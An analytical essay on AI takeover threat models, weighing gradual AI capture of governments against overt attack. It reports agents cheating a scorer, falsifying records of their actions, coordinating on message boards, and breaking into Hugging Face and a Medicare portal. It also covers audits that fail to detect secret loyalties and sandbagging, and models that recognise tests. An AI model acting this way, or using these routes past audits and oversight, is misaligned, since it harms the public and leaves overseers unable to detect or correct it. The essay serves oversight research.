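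At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset also showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded on a small scale. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people.

OpenAI emphasises that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model working under reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that its product guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues agree that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, but they didn't check OpenAI's other claims or investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in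 other circumstances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Cotra's personal view, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

Copies of an AI trying to capture institutions would find it harder in some ways to cooperate than the agents on the board did. Those agents had nearly identical problems and were all working against the same scorer. Copies working in a treasury, an army and a power company would have different users and tasks, so they would need some other shared purpose. Avoiding replacement by a new model might be one, but nobody has seen agents organise around it on this scale.

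The incident is also a poor test of whether governments could protect themselves by buying AI from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, because OpenAI made both models involved. But it weakens the comforting assumption that agents could work together only if they had a secret agreement or a common plan from the start. These agents had neither, and hundreds of them were working together within days.

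### Positions of trust

Agents that can persuade, deceive and cooperate would still have little control over an institution that checked their work. For example, a government that has an AI draft its tender documents still makes the decisions itself, unless the official who signs the documents has stopped judging them or is no longer able to.

Albania has formally gone much further than this, but it is unclear what its AI minister does. In September 2025 its parliament approved a government in which the prime minister, Edi Rama, had made a chatbot called Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had previously helped citizens use a government website, and Rama gave it a role in awarding public contracts. Nobody outside the government can tell what that role is, according to *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), an account of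 the following year in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The head of the public procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that its specifications were barely finished. Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own. A digital expert in Tirana described it as a standard online service with a human face and a name.

Albania's experience also shows that the people who run an AI official hold power over it. A state agency runs Diella, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and prosecutors are investigating allegations that managers at that agency rigged tenders for a criminal group. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to rig tenders. But if Diella had really been choosing the winners, the accused managers would have been the people maintaining it.

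It is also unclear who would answer for Diella's choices. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree in which Rama takes responsibility for setting up and running the virtual ministry, but the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for a decision Diella made.

A list of AI appointments would be a bad guide to how much authority people have given up. Diella has the title of minister but no visible power, and an AI that had captured a ministry would probably have no title. Another way to look for this is to study people's private conversations with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's Claude chatbot in one week of December 2025. It uses "disempowerment" to mean effects on individual users, such as a distorted view of reality, not humanity losing its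 say over the future.

Conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality were rare, at roughly one in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. About one conversation in 300 had signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Harm that seemed to have happened was less common than the potential for it. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations but carried very little risk, perhaps because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

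These conversations came from a consumer product, so they are weak evidence about officials at work. An AI trying to capture a ministry would need particular people to depend on it, and the most dependent users may have no authority. It might still find some dependent users who do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of them will be people who run institutions.

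The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the clearest example of professionals relying on AI for their judgement. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, and a message board with 1.2 million entries. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read the material, using around $400,000 worth of AI computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

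The investigators checked what they could, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents. The investigating agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying to them, but couldn't rule out that it had and weren't confident they would have noticed.

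They were probably right to use AI, since they couldn't have done the work in the time available without it. They also wrote the conclusions themselves and published their doubts. Still, they were in much the same position as a firm's directors who know only what their managers tell them. They were specialists in AI deception and knew that their assistant might be misleading them, but they relied on it because there was too much to read. A tax office with a backlog would have the same reason to rely on an AI and would probably be much less suspicious of it.

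### Long-term plans and political aims

Capture would take much longer than anything these agents attempted. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 spends about two years advising officials before AI can manage without people. The activity that AISI discovered lasted from 25 to 28 July. The main OpenAI message board had been running for about three days when many of its agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Activity on the board then fell sharply, and when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some decided to wait for the service to come back.

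The agents also had little memory of earlier efforts. OpenAI says agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and it wiped one on 6 July. The agent that started the main board two days later didn't know about another that had appeared hours earlier. A plan to capture a government would have to keep the same aim through shutdowns, upgrades and changes of staff. But agents in both incidents left notes or accounts that later agents picked up, which is a simple way for a plan to continue after the agent that made it is gone. This method could become more effective as companies give agents longer tasks and better memories.

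Neither AISI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that wanted influence over a government. The agents that reached deep into Hugging Face's systems searched them for clues about the scorer, and the main organiser of the earlier projects seemed to lose interest when it found nothing useful. An AI that wanted power for its own sake would have had reason to stay. The agents did seek power in Bales's sense, because they collected credentials and access that would help with many tasks, but they did so to pass a test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* mentions agents that tried to hack government websites, but hacking a website is not in itself an attempt to govern.

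This is evidence against the idea that today's systems are already plotting to take over, but it has limits. An AI with long-term aims would have good reason to hide them during a test, though these agents openly discussed their cheating in their written reasoning. More importantly, both incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises, where political influence would not have helped the agents. An experiment to test whether an AI would seek such influence would have to give it a long task, contact with real officials or convincing stand-ins, and a goal that those officials could obstruct.

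## Would the capture of institutions be harder to notice than an attack?

People would notice an overt attack once it had begun, though they might not know at first who had caused the nationwide blackout or the epidemic. The capture of a ministry would be harder to notice because the ministry would go on paying pensions and publishing its accounts.

Noticing a takeover is only useful while people can still stop it. Yudkowsky's one-second attack would be very conspicuous, but nobody would have time to react. A fairer comparison is between a capture in progress and an attack in preparation, because people could still stop either one.

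### Steps that look normal

Human leaders have already found that they can gain more control by small legal steps than by force. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo traces how the usual ways of weakening a democracy have changed since the Cold War. In the 1990s, elected leaders in five countries, including Alberto Fujimori in Peru, suspended the constitution. Between 2000 and 2013, only Niger's leader did. A slower method, which Bermeo calls *executive aggrandizement*, has become more common. An elected leader uses parliament, the courts or a referendum to remove the checks on his power one at a time.

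Turkey is one of her main examples. In 2010, voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a referendum, after which the president could name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014, parliament passed a law that let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

Bermeo gives reasons why such changes meet only scattered resistance. Rules about electoral commissions or voter registration seem too obscure to draw mass protests. When judges and journalists object, the government can dismiss them as special interests. It is also hard to prove that a change has a bad purpose, because healthy democracies amend the same kinds of law all the time. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard (2021) similarly finds from sixteen cases that gradual abuses divide and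 disorient the opposition.

An AI's steps towards capture could look even more ordinary. A ministry might buy a system to draft replies to the public, then extend the contract to cover appeals. The analyst who used to check the drafts retires, and the ministry saves money by not replacing her. Two other departments adopt the same system to share files. Each decision has a sensible business case, and the minister loses control gradually.

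The people best placed to notice a capture would often have reasons not to look, because they benefit from it. A minister gets better briefings, a supplier gets a larger contract, and the official who recommended the AI system gets promoted. Victims of an attack would complain, but if a capture keeps services running, the people who use them may mostly be satisfied.

Watching for one method can also push people towards another. Bermeo reports that blatant cheating on election day has declined, while politicians have turned to quieter methods used long before the vote, such as keeping rivals off the ballot. Some researchers think this happened because international observers made open fraud riskier. If governments monitored AI systems closely for hacking and weapons research but hardly at all for slanted advice, an AI that wanted power would have a similar reason to seek it through slanted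 advice.

The comparison with Turkey is limited because President Erdoğan acted in public. His opponents knew what he was doing but struggled to convince enough other people that it mattered. An AI would hide its part in the changes, which would make capture harder to notice than in any of Bermeo's cases. But Erdoğan could answer his critics by pointing to the elections he had won, and an AI could not. People who discovered that a misaligned AI had been choosing their judges would be unlikely to argue for long about whether the appointments were legal.

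### Measuring control that officials hide

Economists have measured hidden control of governments without catching anyone doing it. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, studied formerly communist countries in Europe and Central Asia, where people had begun to fear that rich businessmen were running the state. They defined *state capture* as firms shaping laws and regulations through private payments to officials. They distinguished it from *influence*, where firms shape the rules without such payments, and from *administrative corruption*, where firms pay petty bribes to affect how officials apply existing rules.

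The data came from a 1999 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, a later article on the same survey, reports that interviewers met managers or owners face to face in 22 countries. They visited 125 to 150 firms in most countries, 250 each in Poland and Ukraine, and 550 in Russia, chosen at random with quotas for size and ownership. Earlier corruption indices had relied mostly on the impressions of outside experts and foreign investors. The interviewers asked firms about their own experience, in enough detail to tell the three kinds of relationship apart.

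Hellman and colleagues found that capture was widespread in some countries and limited in others. Where it was widespread, firms that bought laws grew faster than other firms, but business as a whole grew about ten percentage points less over three years than where capture was limited. The captors were more often new private firms than the old, large, state-linked firms they were trying to compete with, which already had influence and didn't need to pay for it. New firms with poorly protected property rights were almost twice as likely to become captors as those with better protection. These are associations in one survey, so they don't prove that capture caused the slow growth.

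The study is encouraging because no official had to confess. Thousands of people each saw a small part of what was happening, and researchers found the pattern by combining their answers. A government could do something similar by asking its staff and suppliers how often they had rejected the AI system's recommendations in the past year and whether their own decisions had taken effect. It would ask them in private and without using that system.

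However, a manager who has bribed an official knows it. An AI adviser wouldn't need to pay anyone, and an official it had misled might honestly report that nobody had pressured her. In the study's terms, the AI would have influence rather than capture. The survey also measured how common the problem was in a country and couldn't identify which laws somebody had bought. It took place about a decade into the transition, when the oligarchs were already powerful.

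### Rare cases and false alarms

Finding particular compromised systems is harder than estimating how common they are, partly because most systems that look suspicious would not be compromised. For example, using invented numbers, a government might have 10,000 AI systems, 10 of which are secretly working towards goals of their own. A test that catches 90 per cent of compromised systems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag about 9 compromised systems and 100 uncompromised ones.

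The test flags 9 of the 10 compromised systems. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 innocent ones, which is about 100. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 0.08.

An investigator who follows up one of these alarms has a 92 per cent chance of finding nothing. After twenty or thirty fruitless investigations, each annoying a department and interrupting its work, her superiors may well stop paying for them. For half of the alarms to be real, the test would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent systems.

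A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8 real alarms and 1 false one. But an innocent system with odd habits might fail both tests for the same reason.

The example also treats the 10,000 systems as separate, when a real government would probably run many copies of a few models. Inspectors could then spend months on each model instead of an hour on each system. False alarms would be much easier to deal with, but clearing a compromised model would be far more serious, because it would clear thousands of copies.

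Some innocent activities also resemble preparations for an attack, such as a laboratory ordering materials that could make either a vaccine or a weapon. But there are far fewer of these than ministries taking advice from a computer, so inspectors can investigate each one. Once an attack has started, hardly anything innocent resembles it.

### Searching the models for hidden goals

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how good the existing tests are. In each, researchers trained models to have a secret and then had auditors look for it.

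Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first deliberate examples of models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to serve one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. They showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations where it should have appeared, and almost never did the same for a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then varied what auditors knew, from only that models can have hidden objectives to exactly whom the models served.

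In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of hidden behaviours. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

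Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could recognise *sandbagging* (hiding an ability by doing badly in tests). One team at AISI and its partner organisations prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team of three or four people had to identify those two. To confuse the auditors, the first team could give the other three models strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

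| Experiment | What the auditors could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | Question the model and start its answers for it, knowing at most what triggered the loyalty | Found it in 0 per cent of attempts |
| Lamerton and Roger | The same, knowing whom the model served | Found it in 0 to 17 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and technique |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat with the model | Succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations |
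| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, and use the most helpful extra tool | Succeeded in 58 per cent of investigations |
| Taylor and colleagues | Question the model, read its answers and examine its internal activity | Judged 1 model in 5 correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, and also train the model further | Judged 2 models in 5 correctly |

AuditBench's results look the best, but its standard for success was also the easiest to meet. A real investigator with ten theories about a ministry's AI wouldn't know which one to act on. Every model in the set also had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the same methods would wrongly flag a model without one.

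Taylor and colleagues did include harmless models, and false alarms were the main problem. In the first round, the auditors missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, which is worse than random guessing. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the harmless ones were designed to look guilty. Still, this is far from a test that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless models.

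Lamerton and Roger also ran into false alarms. When an automated auditor knew both whom the model served and what triggered its loyalty, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main trained models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations even before loyalty training, because the questions were extreme enough to draw extreme answers. One good check was to ask about other politicians and compare the results, which separated real loyalty from a general willingness to say alarming things.

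Examining a model's internals helped less than one might hope. In AuditBench, the tools that examined internal activity did worse than the best tools that only sent the model text. One method meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigating agent wasted time on false leads. In the sandbagging game, a tool that looked for internal signs of deception correctly identified one sandbagging model, but it was also triggered by the strange habits of models that weren't sandbagging.

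Checking the training data worked better for Lamerton and Roger. They asked an AI monitor to rate 100 conversations from each of several training sets, which contained different proportions of the planted conversations that created the loyalty. When an eighth of the data was planted, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were planted. When about 3 per cent was planted, 1 of the 3 conversations with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, but an auditor needs only one incriminating conversation to start an investigation.

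This method works only if somebody planted the data, so it would not help against a misaligned AI whose goals emerged by accident, unless that AI then tampered with its successor's training. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting models against sabotage, takes this possibility seriously, listing a misaligned AI alongside hostile states, disloyal employees and terrorists. Like an employee, such an AI might have direct access to the training systems. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that training data can pass on traits even when it looks harmless, and that an attacker with enough access could corrupt the software that monitors the model. It recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems they are evaluating.

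All three experiments used models far weaker than today's best, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Researchers trained the secrets in directly, so the models didn't have to work out a plan. A real schemer might reveal more, for example by writing down its reasoning, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. It might also reveal less, by recognising the audit and behaving well until it was over.

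Models that recognise tests are already a practical problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed up AISI's July incident with further experiments and found that, in 45 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test. Anthropic's later models took fewer unauthorised actions but were much more likely to suspect a test, so the investigators couldn't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

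### Time, witnesses and records

The evidence so far mostly suggests that capture would be hard to notice, but people would also have many more chances to notice it than they would an attack. The capture in *AI 2027* takes about two years, whereas a weapon might be ready in months.

A capture can be much harder to notice than an attack in any given month and still be as likely to be exposed in the end, if it takes longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed in each month of a two-year capture. Its chance of being exposed before the end is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent. An attack that took three months to prepare would need a monthly risk of nearly 8 per cent to be as likely to be exposed.

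The monthly risk wouldn't stay the same, though, because an AI that had captured an audit office or a police force could make later discovery less likely. If the risk halved every six months, the total risk of discovery over two years would be only about 11 per cent, and more than half of that would fall in the first six months. The early period is therefore the most valuable time to look, although there is also the least to find then.

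An AI that killed everyone would leave no one to report it, but one that still needs people has to leave potential witnesses in their jobs. The engineers, clerks and accountants who keep the economy running see its decisions every day. Few of them would know whom they were working for, so they might have no secret to betray, but they could still notice something odd. A company that had lost three contracts in a row for no good reason might sue, and a judge could order the ministry to hand over its files.

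A capture also leaves records that can help investigators, such as contracts, payments, appointments and messages, some of them held by banks and courts that the AI may not control. Investigators can return to these records years later with a better idea of what to look for. An attack leaves records too, but an investigation that begins afterward may be too late to matter.

An AI could prepare an attack while doing very little that anyone would notice. If it practised running chip factories and power grids without people, observers might mistake this for commercial success. An overconfident or desperate AI might attack without practising, and then people wouldn't have even that warning.

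Records only help if somebody reads them in time and passes on what they find. In June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI found out in August, and the government learned of it in September. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it was better placed to notice than a ministry would be with a system it had bought.

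Part of the delay came after people already knew. That part depended on how quickly a company told a government, so better tests would not have shortened it. A company that finds something alarming about its most profitable product has to decide whom to tell and when, and an AI trying to capture institutions could benefit from the company's reluctance without doing anything to cause it. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face came to light within days, in part because Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in and had every reason to object.

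Capture is probably harder to recognise than an attack but easier to discover in time, as long as some of the people looking for it don't depend on the AI for information. If the auditors, the newspapers and the courts all rely on the same system as the ministry, the extra two years will help very little.

### Signs of capture and their innocent explanations

Anyone looking for capture would have to rely on signs that usually have other causes. The table lists some of these signs, each with its most likely innocent explanation and a way to check that explanation.

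| Sign | Innocent explanation | A way to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's advice keeps favouring one person, company or country | It picked up a bias from its training data | Change the names in otherwise identical cases and compare the advice |
| Officials hardly ever overrule the AI | It is usually right | Have people who don't use the AI decide a random sample of cases independently |
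| People who question the AI lose their posts | The office is shrinking because of automation | Compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who raised no objections |
| AI systems from rival suppliers give the same advice on a disputed matter | They learned from similar data, or the advice is sound | Question them separately about the reasons, and look for communication between them |
| Records of the AI's activity are missing or altered | Someone deleted old files to save space, or the software failed | Keep a second copy on a system the AI can't reach |
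| Public money flows increasingly to data centres and robotics | Many governments and companies want both | Ask who first proposed each project and what alternatives the decision-makers saw |
| The AI behaves better when it seems to suspect a test | It is commenting on an obviously artificial task | Compare its behaviour in real work, without announcing the inspection |
| The AI doesn't carry out an instruction | The instruction was unclear, or the system made a mistake | Repeat it clearly and have a person check the result |

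Even a striking sign of secret loyalty can be ambiguous. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's publicly stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A secret loyalty to an owner might look just like this. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of the model knowing who had made it. That may well be true, but an outsider who had seen only the answers could not have told whether the cause was a secret loyalty.

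An ignored instruction would be the most direct evidence of capture, and a ministry could test for one without waiting for a real disagreement. It could occasionally overrule the AI on randomly chosen decisions and send someone to check whether the new decision was carried out. An AI that understood the test would give way whenever it had little at stake, so some of the decisions would have to threaten something it might want to keep. For example, the minister could announce that a rival supplier's system would take over procurement for three months, then note who gave her reasons for delay and where they got those reasons.

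## Would the capture of institutions be easier to undo than an attack?

An AI that needs people has to preserve most of what a country would require to recover from the capture of its institutions. Even if a minister found that nobody carried out her decisions, the power stations would be running, the engineers would be at work, and banks and courts would hold records of what had happened. After a mass killing, people might defeat the AI responsible, but they couldn't bring back the dead, and a country that had lost its grid engineers might need years to restore its electricity.

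After exposing the AI, people would still have to stop its decisions from taking effect while keeping hospitals, payments and power supplies working without it. If the power failed for a month, voters might well ask for the AI back.

### Withholding power, chips and labour

Some ways of forcing out an AI that needs people would work much faster than others. Cutting the electricity to a data centre stops its computers once the batteries and generator fuel run out. A strike by the technicians who maintain the cooling might take days or weeks to have the same effect. Refusing to sell new chips would do little until the existing ones wore out.

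People could also impose losses on the AI, for example by destroying servers or seizing the money of companies it controlled. Mohseni points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that this leverage shrinks as AI becomes more productive, unless the damage people can do grows as well. Destroying ten units of output removes a tenth of the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but only a hundredth for one that produces 1,000.

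Refusing to supply something gives people leverage over the AI only if it can't get it elsewhere. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, each group gets no more than it would if bargaining failed, however much the AI depends on the input. Suppose ten companies could each supply all the electricity an AI uses. If nine refused, the AI would buy from the tenth and lose nothing. The tenth couldn't demand much in return, because any of the others might decide to sell and replace it. If all ten refused together, the AI would lose everything it uses electricity for. Leverage therefore requires what Mohseni calls a *chokepoint*, an input that one supplier controls alone or that several suppliers control as a coalition.

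Few real suppliers are this interchangeable. If each of the ten companies could provide only a tenth of the electricity, nine refusals would cut the supply by 90 per cent. No power company can increase its output tenfold overnight, though an AI might move its work to a region with electricity to spare. Chip factories are harder to replace, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Individual technicians are easy to replace, but a national union of them might not be.

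The members of a coalition would also have to keep cooperating. The AI would have good reason to offer a fortune to the first company that left, and each company would know the others had the same offer. If only one company controlled the input, the AI would have just one set of directors to persuade or replace. An AI planning a capture would probably start with such companies, and by the time anyone wanted to use the chokepoint, the AI might control it.

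### The price of removing the AI

As with the automated control room of the electricity grid, removing an AI would cost more the longer people had relied on it. Let *C* be the cost of removing it and *L* the loss from leaving it in place if it is hostile. If *p* is the probability that it is hostile, and removal would work, then officials should remove it when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, as it might be in the first year while the old staff still remember how to do the work, a 5 per cent suspicion would justify removal. In the earlier example of a test for compromised systems, an alarm was genuine about 8 per cent of the time, so a single alarm would be enough. A few years later the staff have left and *C* has risen to 20, so removal requires a 20 per cent suspicion and the same alarm is no longer enough. An AI could make removal harder to justify by taking on more work, which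 raises *C*, and by reassuring officials, which lowers their estimate of *p*. During an overt attack, officials would have much less doubt that something hostile was happening.

For example, governments could keep *C* low by paying some engineers to run the grid without AI for one week a month. They could also replace the AI in one ministry at a time, which would be cheaper than removing it everywhere at once but would warn the AI while it still controlled the other ministries.

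Reversing the capture would hurt some people more than others. The people with the most reason to resist would often be those the AI had already replaced, and a clerk who has lost her job has no work to withhold. A chip engineer could do far more damage by stopping work, but he would probably have less reason to, because he would be very well paid, like the workers in the factory zones of *AI 2027*. Investors and promoted officials would also lose from a reversal. A country that removed its AI while its rivals kept theirs might fall behind them. Fear of this swung the committee's 6–4 vote in that scenario.

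People who wanted a strike would have to believe that others would join, just as Singh's officers did when deciding whether to join a coup. An AI that influenced the news and people's messages could make every strike look small. The police, still human and loyal to the government, might see strikers at a power station as saboteurs. Many countries already restrict strikes in essential services, so the police might not need new powers to arrest the organisers.

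A few well-placed people could sometimes undo a capture without a mass movement. The engineers at a substation could disconnect a data centre in an afternoon. But they would need to know which data centres mattered, and to be protected from a government that still took the AI's advice.

### How often countries have recovered from autocracy

Political scientists have measured how often countries undo a gradual loss of self-government. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries each year from 0 to 1 on its Electoral Democracy Index. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the index to study *autocratization*, a substantial and sustained decline in democracy. An episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts if the total fall reaches 0.10. It becomes a *democratic turnaround* if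 a rise of similar size begins within five years of the end of the decline.

Between 1900 and 2022, 98 of the 204 completed episodes (48 per cent) turned around. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 have done so (about 70 per cent). In 93 per cent of turnarounds, the country ended up about as democratic as before or more so. Nord (2025) updated the count to 102 turnarounds in 198 episodes up to 2023.

These shares depend on what the researchers count. Forty more episodes were still under way at the end of 2022, and if none of them turned around, the recent share would fall from 70 per cent to about 37. But the five-year limit also leaves out slower recoveries. Argentina's military took power in 1976 and gave it up in 1983, which doesn't count as a turnaround because six years passed between the decline and the recovery.

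Democracies in decline usually recovered quickly or not at all. V-Dem found that 46 per cent of the declines that began in democracies turned around after democracy had broken down. In the successful cases, the decline stopped after four years on average and was reversed after six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy regained its earlier level after a decline that lasted more than a decade. The main factors in recent recoveries were independent courts, fair elections, a united opposition, mass protests and support from abroad. Legislatures could do very little once the decline had started.

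*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that nearly 90 per cent of the countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to keep their regained level of democracy for five years. The two that kept it, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Before 1994, most such recoveries had lasted.

Capture is hard to undo partly because autocrats leave loyalists in office. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, but his predecessor's loyalists still filled many of the institutions he wanted to reform. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the government that took office after the 2023 election. New leaders also tend to keep the extra powers they inherit. Bianchi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which removing loyalists lawfully is slow, but breaking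 the rules to remove them quickly weakens the law that reformers want to restore.

People undoing an AI's capture of institutions would face the same problems. Judges and officials whom the AI had favoured would keep their posts after it was removed, and most of them would have done nothing wrong. A new government might also be tempted to keep using the AI's tools for monitoring citizens.

### A ruler that doesn't age and can be copied

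V-Dem's figures describe human rulers, who grow old. Ageing matters less for the quick recoveries, which mostly came well before the ruler would have died. A ruler's death also doesn't guarantee a recovery. Zambia's President Michael Sata began restricting freedoms of assembly and expression and died in office in 2014, but the decline continued under Edgar Lungu until voters removed him in 2021. Ageing matters more once a regime has settled in. Many countries that had been autocracies for decades became democracies in the 1990s, so people who don't restore democracy in the first ten years under a human ruler can still hope for a later chance. An AI that avoided replacement would not give them that chance by dying or leaving quarrelling heirs.

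Copying makes an AI harder to remove in one way and easier in another. A defeated president is one person, but copies of a defeated AI could still be running the treasury and the power company, and others could be on servers abroad. One surviving copy with good notes might start again. However, once inspectors have shown that one copy is hostile, they have reason to distrust every copy of that model, and a government could replace them all with a single decision. Sirisena's government, by contrast, had to deal with the former president's loyalists individually.

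The greatest difference is that an AI might not need supporters. Autocrats fall when soldiers, officials or voters desert them, but people can't desert a ruler they don't know about. Elections, which played a large part in many turnarounds, would not help either, because the AI could go on to advise the next president. The methods that worked against human rulers would therefore start to work only after somebody had exposed the capture. The AI would then be weaker than most autocrats, because it would have no party or devoted followers, only people who had benefited from the capture.

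If an AI captured all the major powers, its opponents would also have no major power to help them from outside. Many of the turnarounds in the 1940s were in European countries that Germany or its allies had occupied, and these depended largely on foreign armies liberating them. During the Cold War, when autocrats could often count on support from abroad, relatively few declines turned around.

Democracies that recovered took an average of six years from the start of their decline, but in *AI 2027*, AI stops needing people about two years after Agent-5 begins advising officials. If a capture moved that fast, people who resisted as quickly as the most successful democracies have would still be too late.

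### Losing the chance before losing control

People could also lose their chance before any AI held political power. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, not the day an AI is visibly in charge. He gives three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI that is still confined to its computers. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
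- Many weaker AIs are spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

In all three, people still hold every office, so an observer looking for a captured ministry wouldn't find one. Kokotajlo allows that influence might decline over several years rather than disappear in one day.

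Mohseni has a result that gives this idea a simple mathematical form. He imagines a population of AIs that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs leave a share *a* of their resources to people. Misaligned ones leave nothing, but monitors take away a fraction σ of their resources when they catch them. The monitors are AIs from the same population, so they catch fewer misaligned AIs as misalignment spreads. If *q* is the chance of catching one when nearly all the monitors are aligned, misaligned AIs die out when their share of the population is below

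1 − *a*/(σ*q*)

and take over when it is above. With *a* at 0.2, σ at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, the tipping point is a half. A population that was 45 per cent misaligned would correct itself, and one that was 55 per cent misaligned would get steadily worse, though the two might look the same to an outsider.

The tipping point depends on where the monitors come from. If people supplied monitors from outside the population that kept catching half of the misaligned AIs, misalignment would die out even if it started at 55 per cent. Similarly, whether the point of no return has passed depends on what people are willing to do. A government that will consider only new laws runs out of options sooner than one that would cut the power to its own capital. In Kokotajlo's second example, people could still slow AI down but won't, though a frightening accident might change their minds. This makes the point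 of no return very hard to locate, and people who wrongly believed it had passed might give up while they could still win.

### Last resorts and their costs

Governments have few good tools for stopping an AI that has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumed an extreme case in which the AI threatens humanity and can survive without human maintainers.

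One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a single warhead would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The results would be very uncertain, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse could also cripple the power grid that people would need for their own defence, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

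Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers behind the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If they all stopped, most attempts to look up a name would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly. The large networks that carry most traffic could withdraw their routes, but many are outside the United States. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, though Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Any shutdown would seriously harm finance, public safety and infrastructure. It would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and destroy it without the internet.

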